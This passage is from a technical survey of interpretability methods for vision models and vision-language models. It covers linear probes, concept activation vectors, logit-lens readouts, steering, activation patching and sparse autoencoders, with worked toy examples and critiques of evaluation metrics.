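ImageNet classifiers rely mostly on texture, so an image with the outline of one object and the texture of another usually gets the label that fits the texture. Yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in such images with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for the texture. The shape became harder to decode in the layers that produce the classification.

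In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs yes-or-no questions about CLEVR scenes, such as whether there is a blue sphere, and trained linear probes on the activations at the position where the model produces its answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on the best layer identified the object's size with 89% accuracy and its material with 84%, whether or not the question mentioned them. A probe could also estimate the number of other objects in the scene, with an average error of 0.6. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" contained hardly any of this information. A probe given only those two scores identified the size 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

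The model may still use the rest in other ways. The scores of the 30 to 40 highest-ranked words were enough to recover the object's colour with 84% accuracy, so the colour does influence the output, though not the choice between "yes" and "no". A general-purpose model may also need the colour to answer a follow-up question. Whether a model uses information depends on the task, which a probe doesn't take into account.

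### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connected concept directions to the model's output. Their starting point is an ordinary linear probe that separates images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length 1, is the *concept activation vector* (CAV), *v*. If *h* is the function by which the rest of the network turns an activation into the score for "zebra", the sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

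S = ∇h(a) · v.

S measures how fast the zebra score rises when the activation moves a tiny distance along *v*. The *TCAV score* is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive.

A layer with two units might have a zebra score of h(a) = 3a₁ − a₂² and a stripes vector of v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (3, −2a₂), so the sensitivity is S = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2a₂ = 1.8 − 1.6a₂. Four zebra photographs with a₂ values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 then have sensitivities of 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −1.4. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. TCAV counts only the signs, so the third photograph, where stripes barely matter, contributes as much as the first.

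Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, with different random images for comparison, and kept it only if the TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. They found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras in GoogLeNet and Inception V3. With only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that "arms" mattered for dumbbells.

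The TCAV paper's best evidence comes from an experiment whose result could be checked independently. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions to see whether they relied on the picture or the caption. The networks relied on the picture for cabs and sometimes on the caption for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the output, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

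TCAV takes the derivative of a class score along a vector that the experimenter has named after a concept, and that name can mislead. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognize striped triangles in artificial scenes where triangles were the only red objects. "Red" got a high TCAV score for this class, although colour had nothing to do with the label and the network made no errors on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The red and triangle vectors had become similar. If a class score rises only along the triangle vector, its derivative along the red vector is still positive whenever the two vectors have a positive dot product. Similarly, a vector for red partly means "not blue" and "not green", because each object in these scenes has only one colour.

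A CAV is also specific to one layer. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes detected crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Such reversals were rare, but they mean a TCAV score from one layer can't establish whether the model as a whole is sensitive to a concept. Where the concept appears in the example images matters too. If stripes always appear on the right, the vector may represent "stripes on the right".

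### Reading an image token as a word

A VLM already contains a set of labelled directions that can be used without any further training. To choose its next word, the language model multiplies its final vector by the *unembedding matrix*, in which each row is a direction labelled with one vocabulary entry. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the matrix has 151,936 rows of 2,560 numbers each. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix, after the model's final normalization, to an image token's vector from an earlier layer. If the token covers a taxi, "taxi" may get the highest score.

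This works only if the earlier layer represents concepts in the same form as the last layer, and early layers often don't. Other methods try to correct for the difference. The embedding lens compares the image token with the model's input vectors for words. J-Lens multiplies the token by a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. Patchscopes inserts it into a separate prompt and lets the model continue from there, but attention can mix in information from that prompt's words.

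iLens, which Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, introduced, runs the remaining layers of the model on the selected token alone. It blocks attention to every other token. With only one token left to attend to, the attention weight is exactly 1, and each attention step reduces to a fixed linear transformation of the token's normalized vector. The MLPs still apply their nonlinear transformations. Over the last fifth of the layers, iLens gradually scales down what each layer adds, because late layers tend to push the vector towards the next word of the answer. The result passes through the unembedding matrix as usual. Everything in the readout therefore comes from the one vector and the model's own weights.

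The tests used 50 samples for each of five tasks. The models received a general instruction to describe the scene, and a readout counted as successful if the right word was among the top ten for at least one image token on the object. COCO supplied the object names. The attributes, such as "tall", and the relations, such as "hold", came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed labels. These are the success rates for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent, averaged over its layers:

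| Method | CLEVR shape | CLEVR colour | COCO object | Visual Genome attribute | Visual Genome relation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 3.7 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| J-Lens | 16.7 | 10.1 | 24.4 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| Logit lens | 28.8 | 14.6 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 21.1 |
| Patchscopes | 26.5 | 17.5 | 51.9 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 25.1 |
| iLens | 77.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 40.4 | 18.9 | 54.7 |

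iLens also finds the right word earlier, on average after 31% of the layers instead of 56% for Patchscopes. Over 14 models, its average success rate was 56.6%, compared with 31.2% for J-Lens. The lead varies a lot between models, and on Qwen3.5-9B it was only about three points over Patchscopes (60.7% against 57.5%).

The colour results may not show that iLens can tell colours apart. CLEVR has only eight colours, and the instruction for these scenes asked for shapes and colours, so a readout that listed all eight colour words for every object would pass every time without distinguishing red from blue. iLens gave the correct colour an average probability of 9%. The relation task has a similar gap, because it looks for the verb in tokens from both objects, and finding "hold" doesn't reveal who is holding what. A nonlinear readout may also compute a concept rather than find it. This is less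 of a concern for iLens than for a trained probe, because iLens uses only operations that the model has already learned. But the model doesn't normally run with its tokens cut off from each other, so a concept that appears under these conditions may not appear in ordinary use.

Lenses mostly return the name of an object, even when its colour or material is also encoded. De Senneville and colleagues therefore use a question to select the attribute. Their method, DaP, prompts the VLM with "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and computes *J*, the matrix of derivatives of the model's final vector with respect to the average of the object's image tokens. If *u* is the unembedding row for "yellow", then *J*ᵀ*u* is a direction for yellow in the image tokens. They had to drop the constant term from this linear approximation because it made blue about 33 times as likely as red whatever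 the image showed. With four options and 16 shots, DaP identified colours with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 55% for the trained probe and 90% for the full model. The gap between DaP and the full model suggests that the model's way of reading colours is only roughly linear.

### Steering and activation patching

*Steering* adds a direction *v* to an activation *a*, giving *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and then runs the rest of the network. If adding the red direction to the image tokens covering a blue cube makes a VLM answer "red", the later layers respond to that direction.

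A direction that works well for reading out a concept may work badly for steering the model. Suppose one unit carries redness plus brightness and another carries only brightness. The best probe for red subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But making an object redder changes the activation by (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would therefore reduce brightness as well as add redness. This may partly explain why de Senneville and colleagues steered better with DaP's directions than with those of earlier methods. DaP also used 256 times fewer training images.

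Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used iLens for steering. They showed VLMs single-object scenes, computed which small change to the object's image tokens would most efficiently raise the probability of another colour and shape, and applied that change in the normal model. Their score averages the gain of the new answer and the loss of the old one. On OmniGen2, it was about 50% for the top-ranked answer, compared with less than 10% for the best alternative method. This demonstrates control over the output, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally encodes colour, because the method searches for any change that works, including changes that photographs of red cubes may never produce.

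*Activation patching* avoids this problem by taking the new activation from a real input. It needs a pair of images that differ in one property, such as a red square and a green square, and three runs of the model:

1. In the *clean run*, the model sees the red square and answers "red".
2. In the *counterfactual run*, it sees the green square and answers "green", and the researcher saves its activations.
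3. In the patched run, the model sees the red square again, but the researcher replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. The later layers then compute an answer from the mixture.

*Intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the patched run gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is that this activation carries the colour, the predicted answer is "green", and 150 such answers in 200 pairs give an accuracy of 75%. Researchers usually include only pairs that the model answers correctly without patching, since otherwise an error could look like an effect of the patch.

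A positive result shows that the difference between the two activations is enough to change the answer in this setting, but that difference may include more than colour. If the green square is also slightly larger, the patch transfers its size too, and replacing all image tokens transfers everything that differs between the images. The result supports a more specific claim when the images are more alike and the patch is smaller.

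A null result from patching is harder to interpret. The model may not use the information, another token may hold a copy of it, or the model may have already used it before the patched layer. The patch may also have moved the scores in the right direction but not far enough to change the top answer. To account for this last possibility, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, measured how often a patch raised the score of the new answer relative to the old one. As a control, they patched in activations from an unrelated image with the same answer as the original. In four VLMs, some properties could still be decoded from the image tokens in late layers, where patching no longer had a consistent effect. The probes correctly detected the information, but a researcher who relied on them alone would have misidentified the layers where the model uses it.

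### When the answer and the decoded information differ

When a VLM gives a wrong answer, a probe can help show whether the model encoded the right one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses images in which the true number of things differs from the familiar one. When Qwen models gave the familiar number, a probe on an intermediate layer assigned more than 50% probability to the true number in 49.8% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In later layers, the familiar number became dominant. *RepProbe* (2026) finds a similar result for the number of repeated actions in a video. A linear probe read the count from the vector the model uses to produce its answer, and was far more accurate than that answer.

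The evidence is weaker in some other cases. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines VLMs that call a blue banana yellow. It finds that the distance between a model's activations for a blue and a yellow banana is about as large when the model is wrong as when it is right, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 for all ten models. The models therefore register some difference between the pictures, but the distance doesn't show whether later layers could extract "blue" from it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) has a similar limitation. On 83 samples where altering the image hardly affected the output of Qwen3-VL, linear probes on the vision encoders of six VLMs could tell altered from unaltered images with 72% to 79% accuracy. This doesn't show that the encoders represent the detail the question asks about, which is harder than registering that the image was altered.

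When a probe outperforms the model's own answers, the information may still have reached the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Let the correct label *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's scores for the two labels be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks label 0 and is right half the time. But the second score is −2 when *Z* is 0 and −1 when *Z* is 1, so the output fully determines the correct label. Adding 1.5 to that score would correct every error. When a VLM prefers familiar answers, the visual information may likewise reach the final comparison between answers intact, and the problem may be a bias in that comparison.

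### Concepts that need more than one direction

The linear representation hypothesis gives each concept one direction and one strength. This suits "has stripes" better than colour or size, which vary continuously. De Senneville and colleagues adopt a revised version in which each kind of attribute has its own region. The activation is a sum of terms for the object, colour, material and so on, and each term is a weighted average of typical examples, such as 70% yellow and 30% orange. A linear map can still extract the whole colour term, but it needs several outputs instead of one.

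Sheta and colleagues tested this for colour with images based on the Stroop effect, people's difficulty in naming the ink colour of a word that names another colour. One image showed the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations for these images with its activations for ordinary pictures of each colour, after reducing both to a few principal components, the directions along which activations for the ordinary pictures vary most. The background colour matched most clearly, followed by the colour the word names and then the colour of its letters. Each match stood out only with several components, so they conclude that colour doesn't lie along a single direction. This rules out one axis for all colours, but each colour could still have its own direction, because several such directions would also take several components to tell apart.

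A curved representation would be a more serious problem. Suppose a network encodes hue as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with red at 0°, orange at 30°, yellow at 60° and green at 120°. The direction (1, 0) works well as a probe for red, giving 1 for red, 0.87 for orange and −0.5 for green. But adding this direction to green, (−0.5, 0.87), gives (0.5, 0.87), which is yellow. Adding it again gives (1.5, 0.87), which points towards orange but lies well outside the circle, where later layers may never have received an input. No amount of the red direction turns green into exactly red. Chiaburu and colleagues list work that found or proposed such structures, including concepts that occupy subspaces of different dimensions and curved surfaces called manifolds. A linear probe for red would be highly accurate whether hue lay on a circle or a straight axis, so telling the two apart requires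 testing many intermediate shades, or steering an activation and checking where it ends up.

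## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into nameable features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, whereas probes and concept activation vectors test for concepts chosen in advance. A few of these directions are enough to reconstruct any one activation, and people work out afterwards what each direction responds to. SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for, and they offer a way to separate the concepts mixed together in polysemantic units. It is much less certain that the directions match the names people give them, and the methods for checking this give conflicting results.

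### Three concepts in two units

*Superposition*, Olah and colleagues' term for a car signal spread over dog detectors, lets a layer encode more concepts than it has units. The smallest case is a layer with two units and three concepts, whose directions are 120° apart:

dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), flower = (−0.5, −0.87).

Neither unit represents a single concept. The first is positive for dogs and negative for cars and flowers, and the second is positive for cars, negative for flowers and zero for dogs. We can still recover the concepts by taking the activation's dot product with each concept's direction and setting negative values to zero. For example, an image with only a car, at strength 2, has the activation (−1, 1.73). Its dot products are −1 for dog, 2 for car and −1 for flower, which become 0, 2 and 0, the correct strengths.

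The scheme fails when concepts appear together. A dog and a car, each at strength 1, add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readout gives 0.5 for both, so the concepts are right but the strengths are halved. If all three concepts are present, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an empty image. The linear representation hypothesis assumes that few concepts are active at once and that their directions are nearly orthogonal, which would keep these errors small. A layer with hundreds of units has room for such directions.

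Sparsity lets an SAE find such directions from the activations alone. If every image contains one of the three concepts, the activations lie on three rays. Four directions along the axes (left, right, up and down) could also describe them, but a car of strength 1 would then need two directions with a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. With one direction along each ray, it needs a single direction at strength 1. A method that rebuilds the activations while keeping the total strength low will therefore use the three rays.

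### The autoencoder and its variants

The encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of strengths *z*, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c), â = Dz + b.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of *E* detects one feature, and the matching column of *D* is its direction. The vectors *b* and *c* are learned offsets. An entry of the dictionary, together with its strength on a given input, is a *latent*. In the toy case, the rows of *E* and the columns of *D* would both be the three concept directions, and the offsets would be zero. Training minimizes

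‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes total strength. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Most variants change how the SAE limits the number of active latents, or which directions it may learn:

- TopK SAEs keep the *K* largest strengths for each input and set the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, which lets a crowded picture use more latents than a plain one.
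- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, below which it counts as inactive.
- Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, learn several reconstructions at once. In the version that Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used, the first 6.25% of the latents have to rebuild the activation as well as they can by themselves, then the first 18.75%, then 43.75%, then all of them.
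- Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, introduced, require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. A standard SAE can put its directions anywhere, including where no image ever produces an activation.

Fel and colleagues point out that older methods such as k-means clustering and principal component analysis solve the same problem as SAEs under different constraints. They compared SAEs with variants of non-negative matrix factorization on four vision models, including DINO and SigLIP, and found that the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity.

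### Whole images or patches

An SAE trained on class tokens, or on CLIP's final embedding, is given one activation vector per image, so its latents describe the image as a whole and can't show where an object is. An SAE trained on patch tokens produces a map for every latent, showing how active it is at each patch. By the later layers, however, attention has mixed information from the whole image into every patch token, so the map may not show where the concept is.

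Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how local the latents are by cropping each picture twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch. Where the crops overlap, the pixels are identical, but each patch has a different position and slightly different surroundings. A latent that describes the patch itself should be active on the same parts of the picture in both crops. In the smallest of three CLIP models, 17,329 of 24,576 latents were stable in this sense. The unstable latents were active mainly on a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors, which earlier research had linked to storing information about the whole image.

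The researchers then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear probes on what was left. Removing the stable latents lowered the mean IoU for outlining objects in ADE20K from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the unstable ones barely changed it, at 26.0. The stable group is more than twice as large, so some of this difference may come from removing more latents. On ImageNet classification, removing the stable latents lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% but raised that of the highest-resolution model from 80.7% to 82.9%. The image-wide latents of the highest-resolution model evidently carry enough information to identify the class.

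The choice of vision encoder also strongly affects whether a latent is most active on the object it is named after. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided labelling visual latents by reusing an SAE built for a language model's text activations, whose latents already had descriptions. They trained the projector of a LLaVA-style VLM so that this SAE could also reconstruct the image tokens. For latents whose description named an object in a COCO picture, they checked whether the most strongly activated image token lay inside the object's box. With a small Gemma language model, it did in 93% of cases for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP, so a "cat" latent on CLIP's image tokens may be most active on the wall behind the cat. CLIP did better with larger language models but never matched DINOv2.

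### What SAEs found in CLIP and DINOv2

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on patch tokens from the second-to-last layers of CLIP and DINOv2, using ImageNet photographs. One CLIP latent responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Both resemble the abstract units that Goh and colleagues found in an earlier CLIP model, but isolating them here required an SAE.

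The closest DINOv2 latent to "Brazil" was active on the Brazilian pictures too, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. The closest match for "accident" also failed on some of the examples. Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned such concepts from language and that DINOv2, which was trained without text, lacks them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a manual search of one SAE's latents. DINOv2 could represent Brazil with a combination of latents, or with a direction that this SAE did not learn.

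SAEs also make interventions easy, because each latent comes with a direction. Stevens and colleagues change one strength from *zₖ* to *z′ₖ* and decode the result. They also add back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Everything else cancels out, which leaves

a′ = a + (z′ₖ − zₖ)dₖ.

This is steering along the latent's direction *dₖ*, except that *zₖ* estimates how much of the feature there is to remove. Suppressing a "blue feathers" latent in a photograph of a blue jay changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" latent in every patch changed the sand in a DINOv2 segmentation to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest nearly unchanged. These are good tests of the labels, since we would have expected a different change if the labels were wrong. However, they are selected examples without a success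 rate. In the sand experiment, the altered activations also passed through only one more layer of DINOv2 and a linear classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, so the experiment shows little about how the rest of the network uses the latent.

Pach and colleagues steered a complete VLM, LLaVA, by putting an SAE between its vision encoder and projector and setting one latent to a fixed value in all patch tokens. The language model, which they left unchanged, then described the picture as if the latent's concept had been added or removed. Kravets and colleagues steered more selectively with their text latents, changing only the image tokens that covered one object. They report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them over the best methods that work on the vision encoder alone.

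Pach and colleagues introduced the *monosemanticity score* to measure how coherent a latent is. It is the average DINOv2 similarity between pairs of images, weighted towards pairs in which both images strongly activate the latent. One latent that responds to close-ups of koalas scored 0.9. To compare the score with human judgment, 71 participants answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more uniform. The majority answer matched the score in 79% of the questions. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

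In layer 11 of CLIP, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best latent scored 0.61 in a BatchTopK SAE with no more latents than the layer has units, 0.84 in a Matryoshka SAE of that size, and 1.00 in SAEs 64 times as wide. Some of this gap is due to how the score works. It rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, and because an original unit is rarely near its minimum, nearly all images get a substantial weight. The unit's score is then close to the average similarity of all images, even if its top images are all koalas. The comparison also covers only the best latents, so it is weak evidence about a typical one.

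### Building sparsity into training

All these SAEs are fitted to a finished model. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed CLIP itself so that its embeddings come out sparse. Two small changes were enough. They made the final embedding 72 times wider (55,296 numbers instead of 768) and passed it through a ReLU. Earlier mathematical work explains why this might help, since matching images to texts with non-negative embeddings is equivalent to a form of non-negative matrix factorization. They also tried penalties and TopK limits in small trial runs, but these forced sparsity from the beginning and hurt accuracy, while with the ReLU it developed gradually.

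The full-size model was trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. An image activates 0.66% of its features on average, or several hundred. Its accuracy across six general classification benchmarks was 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, but it was slightly worse on ImageNet alone (77.1% against 78.0%). It was clearly worse at finding the right COCO caption for a picture (59.9% against 62.7%). Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the model concentrates on the main subject, while COCO captions mention several things.

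Sparse CLIP compares its features with those of existing CLIP SAEs by the average similarity of the images that activate each feature. On ImageNet, a sparser version of the model scored 0.559 and an openly available SAE scored 0.519, while the average similarity between any two ImageNet photographs is 0.485. The improvement is fairly small. More usefully, most Sparse CLIP features respond to both images and text, whereas features from SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings mostly respond to one or the other. Researchers can therefore name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which ones activate it most. One feature responds to pictures of David Beckham and to his name. Earlier in training, the same feature represented goatees and then Ryan Gosling.

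Sparse CLIP also reports steering a VLM built on the sparse embeddings by switching off the features of an ImageNet photograph's true label and boosting those of another label chosen at random. The answers moved towards the new label, but boosting several features strongly often made the model produce abnormally long text. Sparse CLIP's wide final layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so it is unclear whether sparsity or size keeps the accuracy up. Its features also belong to a new model, so they don't explain the CLIP encoders already used in other systems.

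### Splitting, absorption and instability

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with few active latents, which doesn't always produce one latent per human concept. In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents represent one concept. In *absorption*, a general latent is inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent represents them instead. Suppose "bird" and "parrot" have orthogonal directions of length 1, and a photograph of a parrot contains both. Two separate latents need a total strength of 2, while a single latent along bird + parrot needs only √2 (about 1.41), so a training objective that penalises total strength favours the single latent. The "bird" latent is then inactive on parrots, and someone who looks only at this latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent parrots as birds.

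In *feature composition*, the opposite of splitting, concepts that often occur together merge into one latent. In the toy case, a dog and a car together give the activation (0.5, 0.87), which takes two latents, each at strength 1, to represent. One latent at strength 1 would be enough if the dictionary had a fourth direction pointing exactly there. If dogs usually sat in cars, the SAE would therefore learn a latent for dogs in cars.

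Matryoshka SAEs are one answer to the first two problems, because the small first group has to reconstruct activations without the specialized latents. Another answer is that some splitting is harmless. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" could share a latent for yellow and each add a latent of their own. Such an SAE would have no single latent for "yellow throat", but it would have found the reusable parts that a compositional representation should have.

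A more serious problem is that an SAE can learn different features when only the random seed changes. Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE four times on the same data with different seeds. They paired the directions in two dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, that average was about 0.5, even after training on more than 250 million tokens. They interpret this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts surviving and half being new, but it could also mean that most latents have a loosely similar partner. In their example, the second most important latent for "rabbit" in one run had a closest match of only 0.58 in another. Under either interpretation, a latent from a single run is weak evidence that the model has that concept, and a missing latent is even weaker evidence that it doesn't. This applies to the search for "Brazil" in DINOv2.

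Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE to address this problem. It ties each direction to averages of real activations, which raised stability to about the level of older dictionary methods. A relaxed version, which allows small deviations from the averages, reconstructed activations as well as standard SAEs do. It did better than they did at recovering the directions that define a classifier's classes and at separating the objects in a collage. These two tests matter because stability alone is weak evidence that a dictionary is right. A more constrained method will give more similar results each time, even if they are wrong.

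### Testing latents against annotations

Klotz and colleagues measure how well latents match concepts that people have labelled in photographs. They treat each latent as either on or off for an image and score its match with an attribute using F1, which balances precision (the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent). To allow for splitting, they let up to three greedily chosen latents jointly represent an attribute.

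Suppose 10 of 100 birds have a striped belly. Latent A is active on 6 of them and on no other birds. Latent B is active on the other 4 and on one plain bird. Latent C is active on all 10 and on 6 plain birds. The best single latent is C, with an F1 of 0.77. The greedy procedure uses a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, so it starts with A. It then sets aside the 6 birds that A covers and picks B as the best latent for the remaining 4. Together, A and B cover all the striped birds with one mistake, for an F1 of 0.95. The procedure stops when adding another latent no longer improves the F1.

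Such matches can arise by luck, especially in a large dictionary, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. A latent can also match an attribute because of something that usually accompanies it. The latent that best matched "sports ball" in COCO, for example, was active on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To find such cases, they used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect:

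- synCUB has 2,933 pairs of bird photographs in which one of 43 attributes changes, for example from a solid to a striped belly.
- synCOCO has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object disappears, covering 79 categories.

The test checks whether the matched latents switch on when the attribute appears and off when it is removed. Perfect latents would score 2 on synCUB, where each edit adds one attribute value and removes another, and 1 on synCOCO, where edits only remove. People checked every pair in synCOCO. In synCUB, they checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged, and a later sample suggests that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty.

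Klotz and colleagues first tested their measures on an untrained SAE and on random activations, neither of which could be interpretable. The score on edited pairs dropped to nearly zero for both, and the matching score fell clearly. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, hardly changed. A second measure of monosemanticity failed on the bird photographs but not on COCO, and a measure of how well the SAE preserves which images are close neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

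Larger dictionaries had mixed effects. For TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, the matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, beyond which the response to edits declined for three of the four SAE types. Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 latents there but scored lower overall than the other types, so nesting doesn't fully solve the problem. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on birds the Matryoshka SAE was best at the largest size. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries, but their largest has 4,096 latents and they trained only on CUB and COCO. On CUB, two of the SAE types reconstructed new images less accurately as they grew, which suggests overfitting. The recommendation may not apply to an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on all of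 ImageNet.

Supervised linear probes on the same embeddings matched the attributes much better than any SAE, so the embeddings contain attribute information that the latents don't isolate. When an edit left an attribute unchanged, its matched latents still changed state in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, and some of the changes must come from imperfect edits, but 21% is a lot for a latent that is supposed to represent one attribute. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" were active on birds with orange underparts, so they seem to have captured the colour without its location on the bird.

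### Scoring explanations automatically

Annotations cover only the concepts someone has labelled. To test latents without a fixed list of concepts, Chiaburu and colleagues divide each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and use LLaVA to describe every square. For each latent tested, a Gemma language model receives the descriptions for five strongly activating pictures, along with the latent's activation on each square, and generates an explanation of what the latent seems to detect. It then uses that explanation to predict the activations for ten new pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The correlation between predicted and true activations is the latent's explanation score. A latent explained as "green vegetation" scored 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, the average score fell to about zero, so the descriptions carry the relevant information.

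In the user study, 16 people did the same task using the pictures themselves, for two latents, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88 on these, and the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 pictures, the human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but the study tested only two latents, both with clear meanings, so it can't show that the score follows human judgment on latents with less clear meanings.

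The main experiment covered three types of SAE, three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer) and three image sets, with 12,288 latents each. The matching-pursuit SAE in the last row of the table picks one direction at a time, subtracts its contribution and repeats this 100 times. The ranges are over the nine combinations of model and image set:

| SAE type | Latents active | Reconstruction (R²) | Monosemanticity score | Explanation score |
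|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

All the SAEs reconstruct activations well, but this is almost no evidence that their latents can be explained. Among the seven measures that Chiaburu and colleagues compared, only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the wrong sign. For instance, dictionaries with fewer active latents had more similar directions, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis a dictionary should have both few active latents and nearly orthogonal directions. In four of the nine TopK SAEs, at least two directions were practically identical. Neither the explanation score nor the monosemanticity score correlated strongly with any other measure.

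Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish that an SAE is interpretable. That seems right, but two aspects of the experiment may make SAEs look less interpretable than they are. First, most of these SAEs aren't sparse. With 20% of its latents active, a TopK SAE uses about 2,460 latents per patch, whereas Pach and colleagues allowed 20 per image and Klotz and colleagues 32. The only type of SAE with few active latents also had the best average explanation scores.

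Second, their monosemanticity score divides by the number of image pairs, as does the formula in Pach and colleagues' paper, rather than by the total weight of the pairs. If a latent is equally active on 10 identical pictures out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest, dividing by the total weight gives a perfect 1, while dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.00009. A koala latent could reach 0.9 only if the score were divided by the total weight. When it is divided by the number of pairs, the score mostly reflects how often a latent is active, and it does fall from the ReLU SAE to TopK to matching pursuit in all nine combinations. The choice of divisor probably explains why the scores are so far below those of Pach and colleagues, and it may partly explain why the measure doesn't agree with the others.

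SAEs show a smaller improvement over a model's original units on the explanation score than on the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues compared an SAE with the original units of DINOv2 on bird photographs. In the final layer, the SAE latents had an average explanation score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the original units. The difference was larger in layer 5 (0.40 compared with 0.28), and there was almost no difference in layer 2.

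## How much of a classification named concepts explain

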